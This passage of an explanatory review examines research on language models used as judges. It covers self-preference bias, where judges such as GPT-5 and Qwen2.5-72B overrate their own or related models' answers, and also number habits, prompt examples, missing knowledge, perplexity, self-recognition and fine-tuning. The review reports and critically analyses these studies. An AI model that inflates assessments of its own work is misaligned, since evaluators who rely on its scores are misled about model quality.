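Comparing two equally good models avoids this problem, because coin-flipping hardly changes a win rate near 50%. The reference judges split the answers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 52.1% to 47.9%. As judges, Qwen picked its own answers 59.7% of the time and Llama 54.0%. Their DBG scores were therefore 7.6 and 6.1, and coin-flipping could account for at most 2 points of Llama's score and none of Qwen's. These scores are better evidence of self-preference than the much larger ones in the table.

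### What lowered the DBG score

The scores fell when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same style. With an "attractive" style, the pretrained-only Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 and the 70B version from 3.3 to 1.4. With a humorous style, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 8.4 to 5.9. This may mean that judges favour answers in their own style. But DeepSeek-V3 may also have fixed some of the weaker answers, and a smaller quality gap would lower the score even of a judge that picks at random.

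The scores before rewriting differ from those in the table because Chen and colleagues left DeepSeek-V3 out of the reference judges for this test. That change alone seems to have raised one Llama score by 2.9 points and lowered the other by the same amount, so small DBG scores depend heavily on the choice of reference judges.

The researchers also fine-tuned two pretrained-only models on the same chat dialogues, a dataset called UltraChat:

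| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| Pretraining, then UltraChat | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| The developers' own instruction tuning | 6.1 | 7.6 |

The paper's text labels the first row "Instruct" but gives different scores for the Instruct versions. The first row almost certainly belongs to the pretrained-only models, since those are the ones the researchers fine-tuned. If so, shared training data helped Llama, while Qwen's one-point drop is too small to mean much with 500 questions. Qwen's score was also higher after its developers instruction-tuned it, which doesn't fit the paper's general finding that instruction-tuned models are no more biased than pretrained-only ones.

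Chen and colleagues also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the model's output. Each version of Llama-3.1-8B put more attention on its own answers than the other version did. This correlation in two closely related models doesn't show that attention causes the preference.

### How much bias survives a control for weak judging?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add the control that the DBG score lacks. They take questions on which the judge's own answer is wrong, or worse than a rival's, and record the probability that the judge picks it anyway. Then they replace it with another model's answer that also lost to the same rival, and ask the judge again:

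surplus = mean of [P(judge picks its own losing answer) − P(judge picks another model's losing answer)]

A judge that is merely confused will pick both kinds of losing answer equally often, so its surplus will be zero.

The researchers reran four earlier studies, including that of Chen and colleagues, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, only 10.4% of the self-preference they measured on losing answers exceeded the control. The results and conclusion show that the other 89.6% disappears, although the abstract can be read as saying that it survives. Half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant bias, and 44% showed none or a negative one. The 10.4% isn't a share of the DBG score. A judge choosing at random picks its own losing answer half the time, so the starting figure was bound to be large.

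The control reverses the earlier result on size. These are instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the rival:

| Judge's size | Picks its own losing answer | Picks another model's losing answer | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | +3.3 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
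| 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest model, with a DBG score of 41.7, effectively chose at random. The larger models picked losing answers much less often, but when they did, they favored their own.

Some of that advantage may be deserved. Two answers can lose to the same rival and still differ in quality, and a 32B model's losing answers are probably better than a small model's. Roytburg and colleagues found that the judges and their stand-ins had similar overall win rates (a correlation of 0.85), but they may not match on each question.

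Tasks with a correct answer reduce that problem, and some large judges still had a surplus there. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the surplus was 19.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. But a model that wrongly answered C may accept C from anyone, because it makes the same mistake twice. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only stand-in answers with the same mistake. Averaged over mathematics, coding and MMLU, three of eleven judges kept a clear surplus: Llama-3.3-70B (13.5 points), Qwen2.5-32B (11.8) and Qwen2.5-72B (7.9). The other eight were at zero or below.

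When judging news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo picked other models' inferior ones more readily than their own, giving them surpluses between −18 and −23 points. Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced the surplus in some cases and increased it in others.

All of these judges were instruction-tuned. Nobody has applied the control to the pretrained-only Llama, so its score of 25.6 remains unexplained.

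### Judging against a checklist

A rubric breaks a judgement into yes-or-no criteria, such as "the answer contains no commas". This should leave less room for favouritism, especially when a program can check each criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 instruction-tuned models that judged one another's answers. Their main measure is a ratio:

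ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A lenient judge passes many failures from every model, so leniency alone gives a ratio of 1.

On IFEval, a set of simple formatting and wording instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly so: 1.30 for Qwen3-235B and 1.08 for Gemma 3 27B. On LiveCodeBench, where judges decided whether programs met each of a set of tests, the differences were much larger:

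| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it almost never passed other models' failures. It failed only 337 of the 5,685 tests itself, and the 128 failures it wrongly passed are just 2.3% of all tests. With about 32 tests per problem, the 337 failures could come from only a dozen or so programs, yet the paper's confidence interval (16.6 to 24.6) treats every test as independent.

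GPT-5's errors may also be harder to spot than a weaker model's. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all 12 judges assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still 13.7 in the hardest group they report for it in detail, and 14.7 and 7.4 in the next two. When they used only tests that both GPT-5 and one comparable model had failed, the ratio was between 5 and 12, depending on the other model. GPT-oss-120B's ratio, however, fell to 1.1 in the hardest group.

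These controls don't rule out a repeated mistake. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing a program, it may misread it again when judging, even if other judges easily spot the error. GPT-oss-120B, from the same company, was even more lenient toward GPT-5's failures than toward its own, with a ratio of 9.0. Shared misreadings would explain that at least as well as favouritism. A model that repeats its misreadings would still overrate its own answers, but it wouldn't need to recognize them as its own.

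The researchers tested three other possible explanations:

- **Length.** On LiveCodeBench, the combined ratio was 0.9 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own answers and 5.3 for the longest. The trend was weak on medical conversations and absent on IFEval.
- **Perplexity**, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. If judges simply favour familiar text, the bias should vanish among equally familiar answers. On LiveCodeBench the ratio was still 1.5 in the most familiar quarter. The other quarters say little, because a judge's own answers seldom fall in them.
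- **Self-recognition.** Nine judges with public weights also guessed whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench their ratio was 1.9 for answers they correctly claimed and 0.7 for answers they failed to claim. The difference was small on IFEval, at 1.2 and 1.1.

The last result is weaker evidence for recognition than it looks. A judge may be more likely to label an answer as its own because it rates the answer as correct, which would produce the same pattern.

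The effect of self-preference on final scores was clearer in HealthBench's medical conversations. A program can't check HealthBench's criteria, so the researchers used a majority vote of five models as the reference. After they subtracted each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself 1.5. GPT-oss-120B took 1.1 points off its own score, and Gemma 3 12B took off 2.1. A difference of 4.6 points could easily change a ranking of leading models. GPT-5's true figure may be higher, because the reference included another OpenAI model. Leaving that model out raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.5 to 1.7.

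On IFEval, self-preference was stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they used a rubric or gave a score, though this test didn't include GPT-5 or the Claude models. Most evidence on self-preference comes from direct comparisons, so it may overstate the problem for judges that score one answer at a time. A majority vote of five judges from different model families lowered the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.2 to 4.2 but didn't remove the bias.

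### Judges that underrate themselves

In *UDA*, presented at the AAAI conference, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten instruction-tuned models answer 500 difficult prompts and judge one another's answers in pairs. They compared each model's rating of itself with the other judges' ratings of it. The differences ranged from −38% for GPT-4o to +90% for GLM-4-Flash. On a second set of 100 prompts, they ranged from −21% to +56%.

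The percentages make these two judges look more different than they are, because each gave itself a win rate 16 points away from its average. GPT-4o averaged 42% but gave itself 26%, while GLM-4-Flash averaged 18% and gave itself 34%. GLM-4-Flash may just be a poor judge, since one with no self-preference that flipped a coin on half its comparisons would also have given it 34%. Coin-flipping can't explain GPT-4o's result, because it would have raised the 42% towards 50%.

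Seven of the ten models gave themselves a higher win rate than the judges gave them on average. This doesn't prove bias, even for the strong models. If the other judges make random mistakes, they pull a strong model's win rate down towards 50%, so a more accurate judge will rate that model higher, even if the judge is the model itself. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement between judges, but disagreement alone can't show which judge is right.

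Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, a study of 20 models, by comparing answers of equal quality. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every model's answers to 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 10, and treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended tying a bag of vinegar around a showerhead to clean it. The researchers counted how often a judge picked its own answer in these pairs, then subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that didn't include its answers. They first excluded judges that picked the better answer less than 80% of the time when the scores were at least 2.5 points apart, which deals with most of the coin-flipping problem.

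More capable judges were often as biased as weaker ones, and sometimes more biased. This fits the pattern Roytburg and colleagues found among the Qwen models. Having judges compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

The main weakness is the definition of "equal". The two scoring models, GPT-5 and Gemini, differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the 0.25 points allowed between two "equal" answers. Three human experts agreed with 79.8% of the resulting labels ("equal" or "unequal") on a set of cases chosen because they were close. Random scoring errors wouldn't favour any particular judge, but if GPT-5 and Gemini both undervalue some model's style, that model will look biased when it disagrees with them.

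### Does the bias extend to related models?

Models sometimes overrate their own answers and those of related models, though how much depends on the task. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined judges that handle images as well as text. Every model it tested showed some self-preference, though GPT-4o showed relatively little. When Qwen-based models judged one another, they showed a preference for the related model in nine of the 12 pairings. On LiveCodeBench, Pombal and colleagues also found that most judges overrated programs written by related models.

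*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, November 2026) compared how models trained to have different characters judged stories. A judge's character changed the scores it gave to identical stories, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. Sharing a family didn't help a judge recognize the author's character either. The family effect was much weaker than in programming, possibly because stories have no correct answer that related models could get wrong in the same way.

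The evidence therefore doesn't show that language models in general favour their own answers. The best evidence of self-preference is for some instruction-tuned models, mostly larger ones: Qwen2.5-32B and 72B, Llama-3.3-70B, and GPT-5. Even for these, it comes largely from cases where the model's own answer was wrong or inferior, and part of it may reflect the model making the same mistake when judging as when answering. Many small judges that looked strongly biased were mostly guessing, and GPT-4o underrated itself in at least one large comparison. For pretrained-only models, the existing scores can't separate self-preference from poor judgement.

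## Why do untuned models score differently from experts?

On questions with a right answer, the best-supported explanation is that the judging model can't work out the answer itself. Its tendency to favour certain numbers and the examples in its prompt also affect scores, sometimes by a lot, but correcting for them usually brings its scores only slightly closer to people's. Two older explanations of self-preference, that models favour familiar text and that they recognize their own, are less well supported.

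These causes should produce different experimental results. If a judge tends to write "4" whatever it is grading, renumbering the scale should change its verdicts. If it lacks the relevant knowledge, renumbering should have little effect, while giving it a correct reference answer should have a large one. Nearly all the judges in these experiments were instruction-tuned, so the results can't show whether a fault began in pretraining or in instruction tuning.

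### Habits about which numbers to write

A model writes its score as text, and it may be more likely to produce some numbers than others. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 5, a model without this bias would give each number a probability of 20%, but many models' probabilities are far from that.

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, use the gap to measure the habit and then remove it. They average the model's probabilities over ten wordings of the request for a random number, and correct the judge's probability for each score y:

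corrected P(y) ∝ P(y) × (U / R(y))^λ

Here R(y) is the probability of y as a "random" number, U is the equal share (0.2 on a five-point scale), and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a model gives 4 half the time when asked for a random number, and each of the other four numbers 12.5% of the time. When it judges an answer, it gives a 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 3. With λ = 1, the correction multiplies the first probability by 0.4 and the second by 1.6. After rescaling so that they add up to 100%, the 4 has 27% and the 3 has 73%, and the average score falls from 3.6 to 3.27.

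Asato and colleagues tried this on four untuned chat models and one tuned judge, Prometheus. In the better version, the prompt described the grading task before asking for a random number. For the coherence of news summaries, the average rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.38, and the mean squared error fell from 2.15 to 1.02. For the helpfulness of chatbot replies, the correlation barely changed, from 0.130 to 0.138.

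Much of the improvement came from one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its error on the summaries fell from 4.86 to 1.12, and its correlation on a sentence-similarity task rose from 0.07 to 0.47. Mistral-7B-Instruct hardly changed on either. Number habits therefore seem to be a serious problem for some models and a minor one for others. The method also needs some human scores, which the researchers used to choose λ.

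A more direct test renumbers the scale. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed rubrics so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant "very poor". A judge that follows the descriptions should now write 1 where it used to write 5. The researchers converted each reversed score s back with 6 − s and counted exact matches with the original scores. Judges don't always repeat themselves, even at settings meant to remove randomness, so the researchers also ran the normal prompt twice:

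deficit = (agreement between two normal runs) − (agreement between a normal and a reversed run)

Seven instruction-tuned judges were tested on five benchmarks to measure their deficit, the drop in a judge's agreement with its own scores when the scale is reversed. The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations and above two percentage points in 30. On news summaries, Gemma-4-31B matched its own score 97.7% of the time when the scale stayed the same but only 80.8% after the reversal, while GPT-5.4 went from 86.2% to 81.9%. Gemma's deficit is about four times as large, although the two judges' agreement after the reversal is similar.

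Reversing the scale doesn't change the judge's knowledge, its familiarity with the text or the text's author, so none of those can explain the deficit by itself. However, scales on which 1 is best are less common, and a judge may misread one. Running the reversed prompt twice doesn't rule out a misreading, because the judge could make the same mistake both times.

The deficit tended to be smallest when the judge could check a summary's claims against the article, and larger for coherence and relevance, which can't be checked this way. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on the numbers when they have less other evidence. But GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern.

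Averaging a judge's scores from the two scale directions only slightly improves its agreement with people, so this bias probably explains little of the disagreement. A judge that writes 4 whichever way the scale runs ends up with a 4 and a 2 once the reversed score is converted, so every answer averages 3. This removes the inflation, but the judge still can't tell answers apart. For real judges, averaging raised the correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but never by more than 0.04, and the correlations still lay between 0.27 and 0.41.

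Some of that small gain came from having two scores instead of one. For four of the judges, Kim and colleagues also averaged two runs in the same direction. Averaging a normal run with a reversed one didn't clearly beat both two normal runs and two reversed runs in any of 20 comparisons. Mixing directions cancels a number habit completely only if the errors in the two directions are equal and opposite, so this test can't measure the habit's effect precisely, but it suggests that most of the disagreement has other causes.

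### Examples in the prompt

Developers often put a few graded examples in a judge's prompt to show what they want. The verdicts in those examples can affect how lenient the judge is.

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had a judge accept or reject short answers to questions about videos by comparing each with a reference answer. The paper calls the judge LLaMA-3.1-8B, which leaves open whether it was the instruction-tuned version. The prompt held four examples, and the researchers varied how many of them showed an acceptance. The judge marked the same 200 answers from each of two datasets every time:

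| Accepting examples, out of four | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Two (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Three | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdicts | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Three accepting examples pushed the judge 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human figure. Three rejecting examples didn't push it below.

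Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards "yes", so examples of accepted answers strengthened that lean, while examples of rejected answers had to cancel it first. The table doesn't support this very well, because with balanced examples the judge accepted about as many answers overall as people did. The researchers didn't record the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which could have been used to test the idea.

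The whole jump also comes from one set of four examples, which had a different mix of question types from the other sets. The experiment is good evidence that examples can inflate a judge's scores, but weaker evidence that they can only inflate them, especially as nobody tried a set of four examples that all rejected the answer.

Balancing the examples also helped less than it appears to from the table. With the first balanced set on NExT-QA, the judge gave the wrong verdict on 82 of the 200 answers. It wrongly accepted 40 and wrongly rejected 42, so its acceptance rate was still only one point from the human rate.

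### Questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, asked whether a judge can grade answers to questions it would get wrong itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the reference answers to these 40, and the researchers corrected the 15 that had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

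Six chat models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges. Because each judge had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong.

These are the kappas between judge and experts when the judge had to pick the correct one of two answers:

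| Judge | Question it got right, no reference | Question it got right, expert reference | Question it got wrong, no reference | Question it got wrong, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

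Without a reference, Phi-4 agreed with experts no better than chance when marking answers to questions it had got wrong itself. An expert reference restored most of the lost agreement, although the questions and answers stayed the same. The judges had therefore done badly mainly because they lacked the right answer, not because harder questions are harder to mark for other reasons.

A further test shows that a reference can help even if a model wrote it, as long as it is correct. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own verified answer and 0.69 with an expert's reference. Kappa fell to 0.21 when people edited the expert references to contain a mistake.

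This also explains why having the judge write its own reference first doesn't reliably help. On questions GPT-4o had got right, doing so raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86. On questions it had got wrong, its kappa went from 0.30 to 0.16, though the margins of error on those two figures overlap.

The study tested 2024 models on marking answers to questions chosen to have clear answers. A newer model will be able to answer more of these questions, so it should judge answers to them better, but the same problem should return with harder questions. The study can't show how much ignorance affects judgements of style or coherence, where there is no reference answer to check against.

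Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, also report that models that do better at a task judge answers to it more accurately. They had 11 instruction-tuned models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and programming. Among pairs with exactly one correct answer, the correlation between a model's accuracy as a judge and its accuracy at the task was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for programming.

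These correlations are less informative than they look, because one of the two answers was always the judge's own. A judge that always picked its own answer would be right whenever that answer was correct and the other was wrong, so better solvers would score higher as judges even if none of them could judge.

When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answer in mathematics with another model's, and only its own was wrong, it still picked its own 86% of the time. That could be favouritism, or the judge could be bad at spotting wrong answers to questions it can't solve. Roytburg and colleagues used a control that replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. This removed most of the measured self-preference across the studies they reran, including the one this figure comes from, although Qwen2.5-72B was among the judges that still favoured their own wrong answers more than another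 model's. Much of the apparent favouritism therefore seems to be difficulty recognizing wrong answers, whichever model wrote them.

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned before giving a verdict, perhaps because reasoning gave them a second chance to solve the problem. But the lowest rates came from separate models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. Those models may have been better at the tasks, so comparing them with the other judges doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning while judging.

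### Familiar text

In 2024, researchers proposed two explanations for self-preference that don't depend on the judge's knowledge. The first uses perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading everything before it, and the text has N tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the text's perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Models mostly write tokens to which they give high probabilities, so their own text usually has a low perplexity for them. A judge that favours low-perplexity text will then favour its own, even if it can't identify the author.

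Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The judges were eight chat models of the time. The researchers first measured each judge's self-preference as

bias = P(judge agrees | users preferred its answer) − P(judge agrees | users preferred the other answer)

GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers and 42.5% of the votes against them. The difference gives it a bias score of 0.52, the highest of the eight models. Three weaker models had negative scores.

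This measure gives models higher bias scores for writing good answers. Suppose GPT-4's answer really was better in 95% of pairs, and users voted for the worse answer 10% of the time. GPT-4 would win 86% of the votes, close to the 88% it actually won. A perfect judge with no self-preference would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 32% of the votes against it, because most of those would be users' mistakes, and so would get a bias score of 0.67. GPT-4's score of 0.52 therefore doesn't establish that it favoured itself.

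The perplexity test is more convincing. Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with the users' choices in each group. For four of the six models they could test, perplexity affected the judge more than it affected users, and the judge's own answers did no better than other models' answers with a similar perplexity difference. We would expect this if judges favour familiar text regardless of who wrote it.

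The six models didn't include GPT-4, which had the highest bias score, because its perplexities weren't available. The researchers also didn't change the perplexity of a text while keeping its quality the same. Judges may instead respond to something that tends to accompany low perplexity, such as a conventional structure. The style-rewriting experiment on self-preference comes closer to such a test, but the rewriting may also have improved the answers.

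Later work suggests that familiarity only partly explains self-preference. The self-preference that Pombal and colleagues found in programming persisted among the most familiar answers. But in the most familiar quarter of answers in medical conversations, judges passed their own failed answers only 1.03 times as often as other models' failed answers, so little self-preference remained when familiarity was similar.

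### Recognizing its own text

The rival explanation is that a model favours its own text because it recognises that text as its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested three instruction-tuned models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B) on summaries of news articles. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time.

To test whether models prefer their own text because they recognize it, the researchers changed how well models could recognize it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries of 500 articles, with the model's own summary as the target. Both then recognized their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Across the fine-tuned versions, preference for a model's own summaries increased almost linearly with its ability to recognize them.

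The researchers also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length of summaries or counting vowels, and these models fell on the same line. Panickssery and colleagues take this as support for the link, but the training may instead have made the models' choices depend less on the order of the summaries. Both measures come from a choice between the same two summaries, and before fine-tuning that choice often depended on which came first. Llama 2 reversed its preference 89% of the time when the summaries swapped places, and GPT-3.5 did so 58% of the time. Averaged over both orders, such a model scores close to 50% on both measures. Any training that reduces the effect of order could move both scores away from 50% together.

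The results for individual pairs are mixed too. For GPT-3.5, the correlation between recognizing a summary and preferring it rose from 0.41 to 0.74 after fine-tuning on one of the two sets of articles. For Llama 2 on the same articles, it fell from 0.73 to 0.58, even though the model's recognition had improved.

In another test, the prompt stated who had written each summary, sometimes falsely. On one set of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own. On the other set, swapping the labels made no clear difference, and Llama 2 showed no clear effect on either set. This shows that a label can sway a judge, but not that judges recognize their own unlabelled text and score it higher for that reason. Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation doesn't prove causation.

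Later controls further weakened the case that self-recognition explains self-preference. The same GPT models chose other models' inferior news summaries more readily than their own inferior ones. Roytburg and colleagues also reran a reading-comprehension experiment from a study that had tried to remove self-preference by disguising the author's wording. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had picked their own wrong answers 30.0% and 33.5% of the time, but they picked other models' wrong answers even more often, so they showed no self-preference for recognition to explain. Only Llama 4 Scout picked its own wrong answers more often than other models', by 6.5 points.

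Recognition may still matter in programming, but the evidence there doesn't show whether judges recognize a program first or approve of it first.

### A direction inside the model

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in the judge's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces for each token. We can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a consistent difference between the lists for two kinds of input as a direction in that space.

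The researchers took answers to 4,500 questions and added cues that shouldn't affect the score. For example, they put "GPT-2:" before an answer or added a note that most reviewers had found it unhelpful. Seven untuned judges scored the answers from 1 to 10 with and without the cues. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B, while favourable ones mostly had little effect. However, stating that an answer had been carefully revised raised Llama-3.1-8B's scores by about 0.8 points.

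Xu and colleagues then studied the activations of three judges with public weights. They selected answers whose score had changed by at least two points and subtracted the activations without the cue from those with it. Several ways of summarizing these differences gave similar directions. To test whether a direction v affects the score, they added a multiple of it to the activations h at one layer and let the model carry on as usual:

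h′ = h + αv

With a positive α, answers without a cue received scores like those of cued answers. With a negative α, cued answers returned to roughly their original scores. Random directions of the same length had less than a tenth of the effect, so the result doesn't come from disturbing the model in general.

Using the direction for a different cue had 40% to 50% of the effect of using the matching one, still well above the effect of a random direction. Xu and colleagues conclude that each type of cue has its own direction and that these directions partly overlap. The overlap could include a general tendency to lower the score, whatever the reason. They claim that changing the direction is enough to change the score, but not that the model normally arrives at biased scores this way.

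A simple formula based on the directions helped predict which answers would lose at least a point because of a cue. On three benchmarks not used in training, given one answer that lost at least a point and one that didn't, the formula ranked them correctly 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text.

This experiment explains how a cue affects the score inside the model, but not why training made the model sensitive to the cue. It also provides little evidence about inflation or compression. Most of the cues lowered scores, and the "fair" score that steering restored was the judge's own score for the answer without the cue. The experiment did not test whether steering brought the judge closer to human experts.

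### What experts have that the models lack

*No Free Labels* includes a question about how to account in 2023 for a two-year lease on some telephones that starts on 1 April 2023, with $3,000 due at once and $9,000 at the end of each year. The expert spreads the $21,000 evenly over the two years, which gives $7,875 for the nine months to December, and records the $4,875 not yet paid as an expense still owed. The accounting standard normally requires a lease to be recorded as an asset and a debt, but it allows the expert's method for items of low value. A judge that misses this exception could reject a correct answer, even if its arithmetic is right.

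The finance experts also checked facts. They had the reference answer and could look up anything, but not with a chatbot. They marked a whole answer wrong if any part of it was wrong, whereas another field might give it half marks. The answer itself doesn't determine which convention applies, so a judge that hasn't been given the convention has to guess.

The same applies to a middling score. An experienced examiner has read hundreds of essays and has a sense of what an ordinary 3 looks like in that exam. The essays by learners of English show what can happen without that sense. People often gave them one of the top two levels, but the model judges hardly ever did.

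Relabelling the scale can correct that kind of disagreement, as well as a consistent tendency to score too high or too low, provided the judge already ranks the answers in roughly the right order. This requires only enough human scores to work out which human score the judge's 4 corresponds to. Relabelling can't correct a preference for familiar text or a reaction to a reviewer's note, because these lead the judge to give different scores to equally good answers. Removing the note, or using a judge from another model family, is more likely to help.

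A judge that can't tell whether an answer is correct needs knowledge, which can come from outside the model. With expert references, the small Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the finance experts better than GPT-4o did without references.

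## What does fine-tuning on human judgements do to a judge's scores?

Fine-tuning on human scores teaches a judge how often people give each score, which is enough to remove a consistent tendency to score too high or too low. It makes the judge better at telling good answers from bad ones only if the model can learn what separates them. Even a perfectly tuned judge's scores can look inflated, because developers have to turn its probabilities into a single score and because the scores should be somewhat compressed.

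### From human scores to a tuned judge

*On the Limitations of Fine-tuned Judge Models for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to fine-tune a judge. Developers collect answers and evaluations of them, write a prompt, and train a model to produce the evaluation given the prompt.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *SciEval*, did this with expert scores for school science lessons on 13 criteria, each scored from 1 to 3, or 0 for "not applicable". Two education researchers took the scores from official reviews of whole teaching units and matched them to single lessons. On the first 29 lessons, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.23. After two meetings to settle the rules, they scored the same lessons again and reached 0.72. On 24 lessons they both scored later, kappa was 0.86. These figures mostly show that two people can transfer scores from a report in the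 same way, which is easier than agreeing on the quality of a lesson.

The researchers trained the model on 218 lessons and kept 55 for testing. They kept all 13 scores for a lesson in the same set, so the model wasn't tested on any lesson it had seen in training. But lessons from one unit could be in both sets, and their scores came from the same review, so the test may still have been too easy.

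The target in a training example can be the score alone, or a written justification that ends in the score:

> **Prompt:** Rate the answer below from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent). Question: Why does ice float? Answer: Water expands when it freezes, so ice is less dense than the water around it.
>
> **Target, score only:** 4
>
> **Target with justification:** The answer gives the right cause and is easy to follow, but it doesn't explain why water expands when it freezes. So the overall score is 4.

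During training, the model assigns a probability to each token of the target, and the loss is low when those probabilities are high:

loss = −Σ log p(target token | prompt and earlier target tokens)

This is the cross-entropy loss. The sum leaves out the prompt's tokens, because otherwise much of the training would go into reproducing the rubric and the lesson, which averaged about 5,900 words in *SciEval*. After each batch of examples, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss.

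Li, He and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and used a cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA. It freezes each large weight matrix W and trains only a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, with r kept small. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix with r = 8, that means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

If the training target is only the score "4", the loss is essentially −log p(4). If a 30-token justification comes before the score, the score is one of more than 30 terms, and most of the loss comes from the justification's wording. Some developers therefore compute the loss on the score tokens alone.

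A judge tuned on another model's justifications can score less accurately when it writes its own. In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on about 100,000 answers that GPT-4 had scored and commented on. When the tuned judge read GPT-4's justification for a training answer, its score had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.12 points. When it wrote its own justification for the same answers, the error was 0.63. It had apparently learned to infer the score from GPT-4's comments, which it wouldn't have when judging new answers. The researchers then went back to the original model and trained it on the tuned judge's justifications, paired with GPT-4's scores. Both errors were then 0.45.

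### Why offset is easier to correct than discrimination

Take a group of answers that the model can't tell apart. Suppose people give score k to a share qₖ of them, and the judge gives that score a probability pₖ. Its average loss on the score token is

−Σ qₖ log pₖ = −Σ qₖ log qₖ + Σ qₖ log(qₖ / pₖ)

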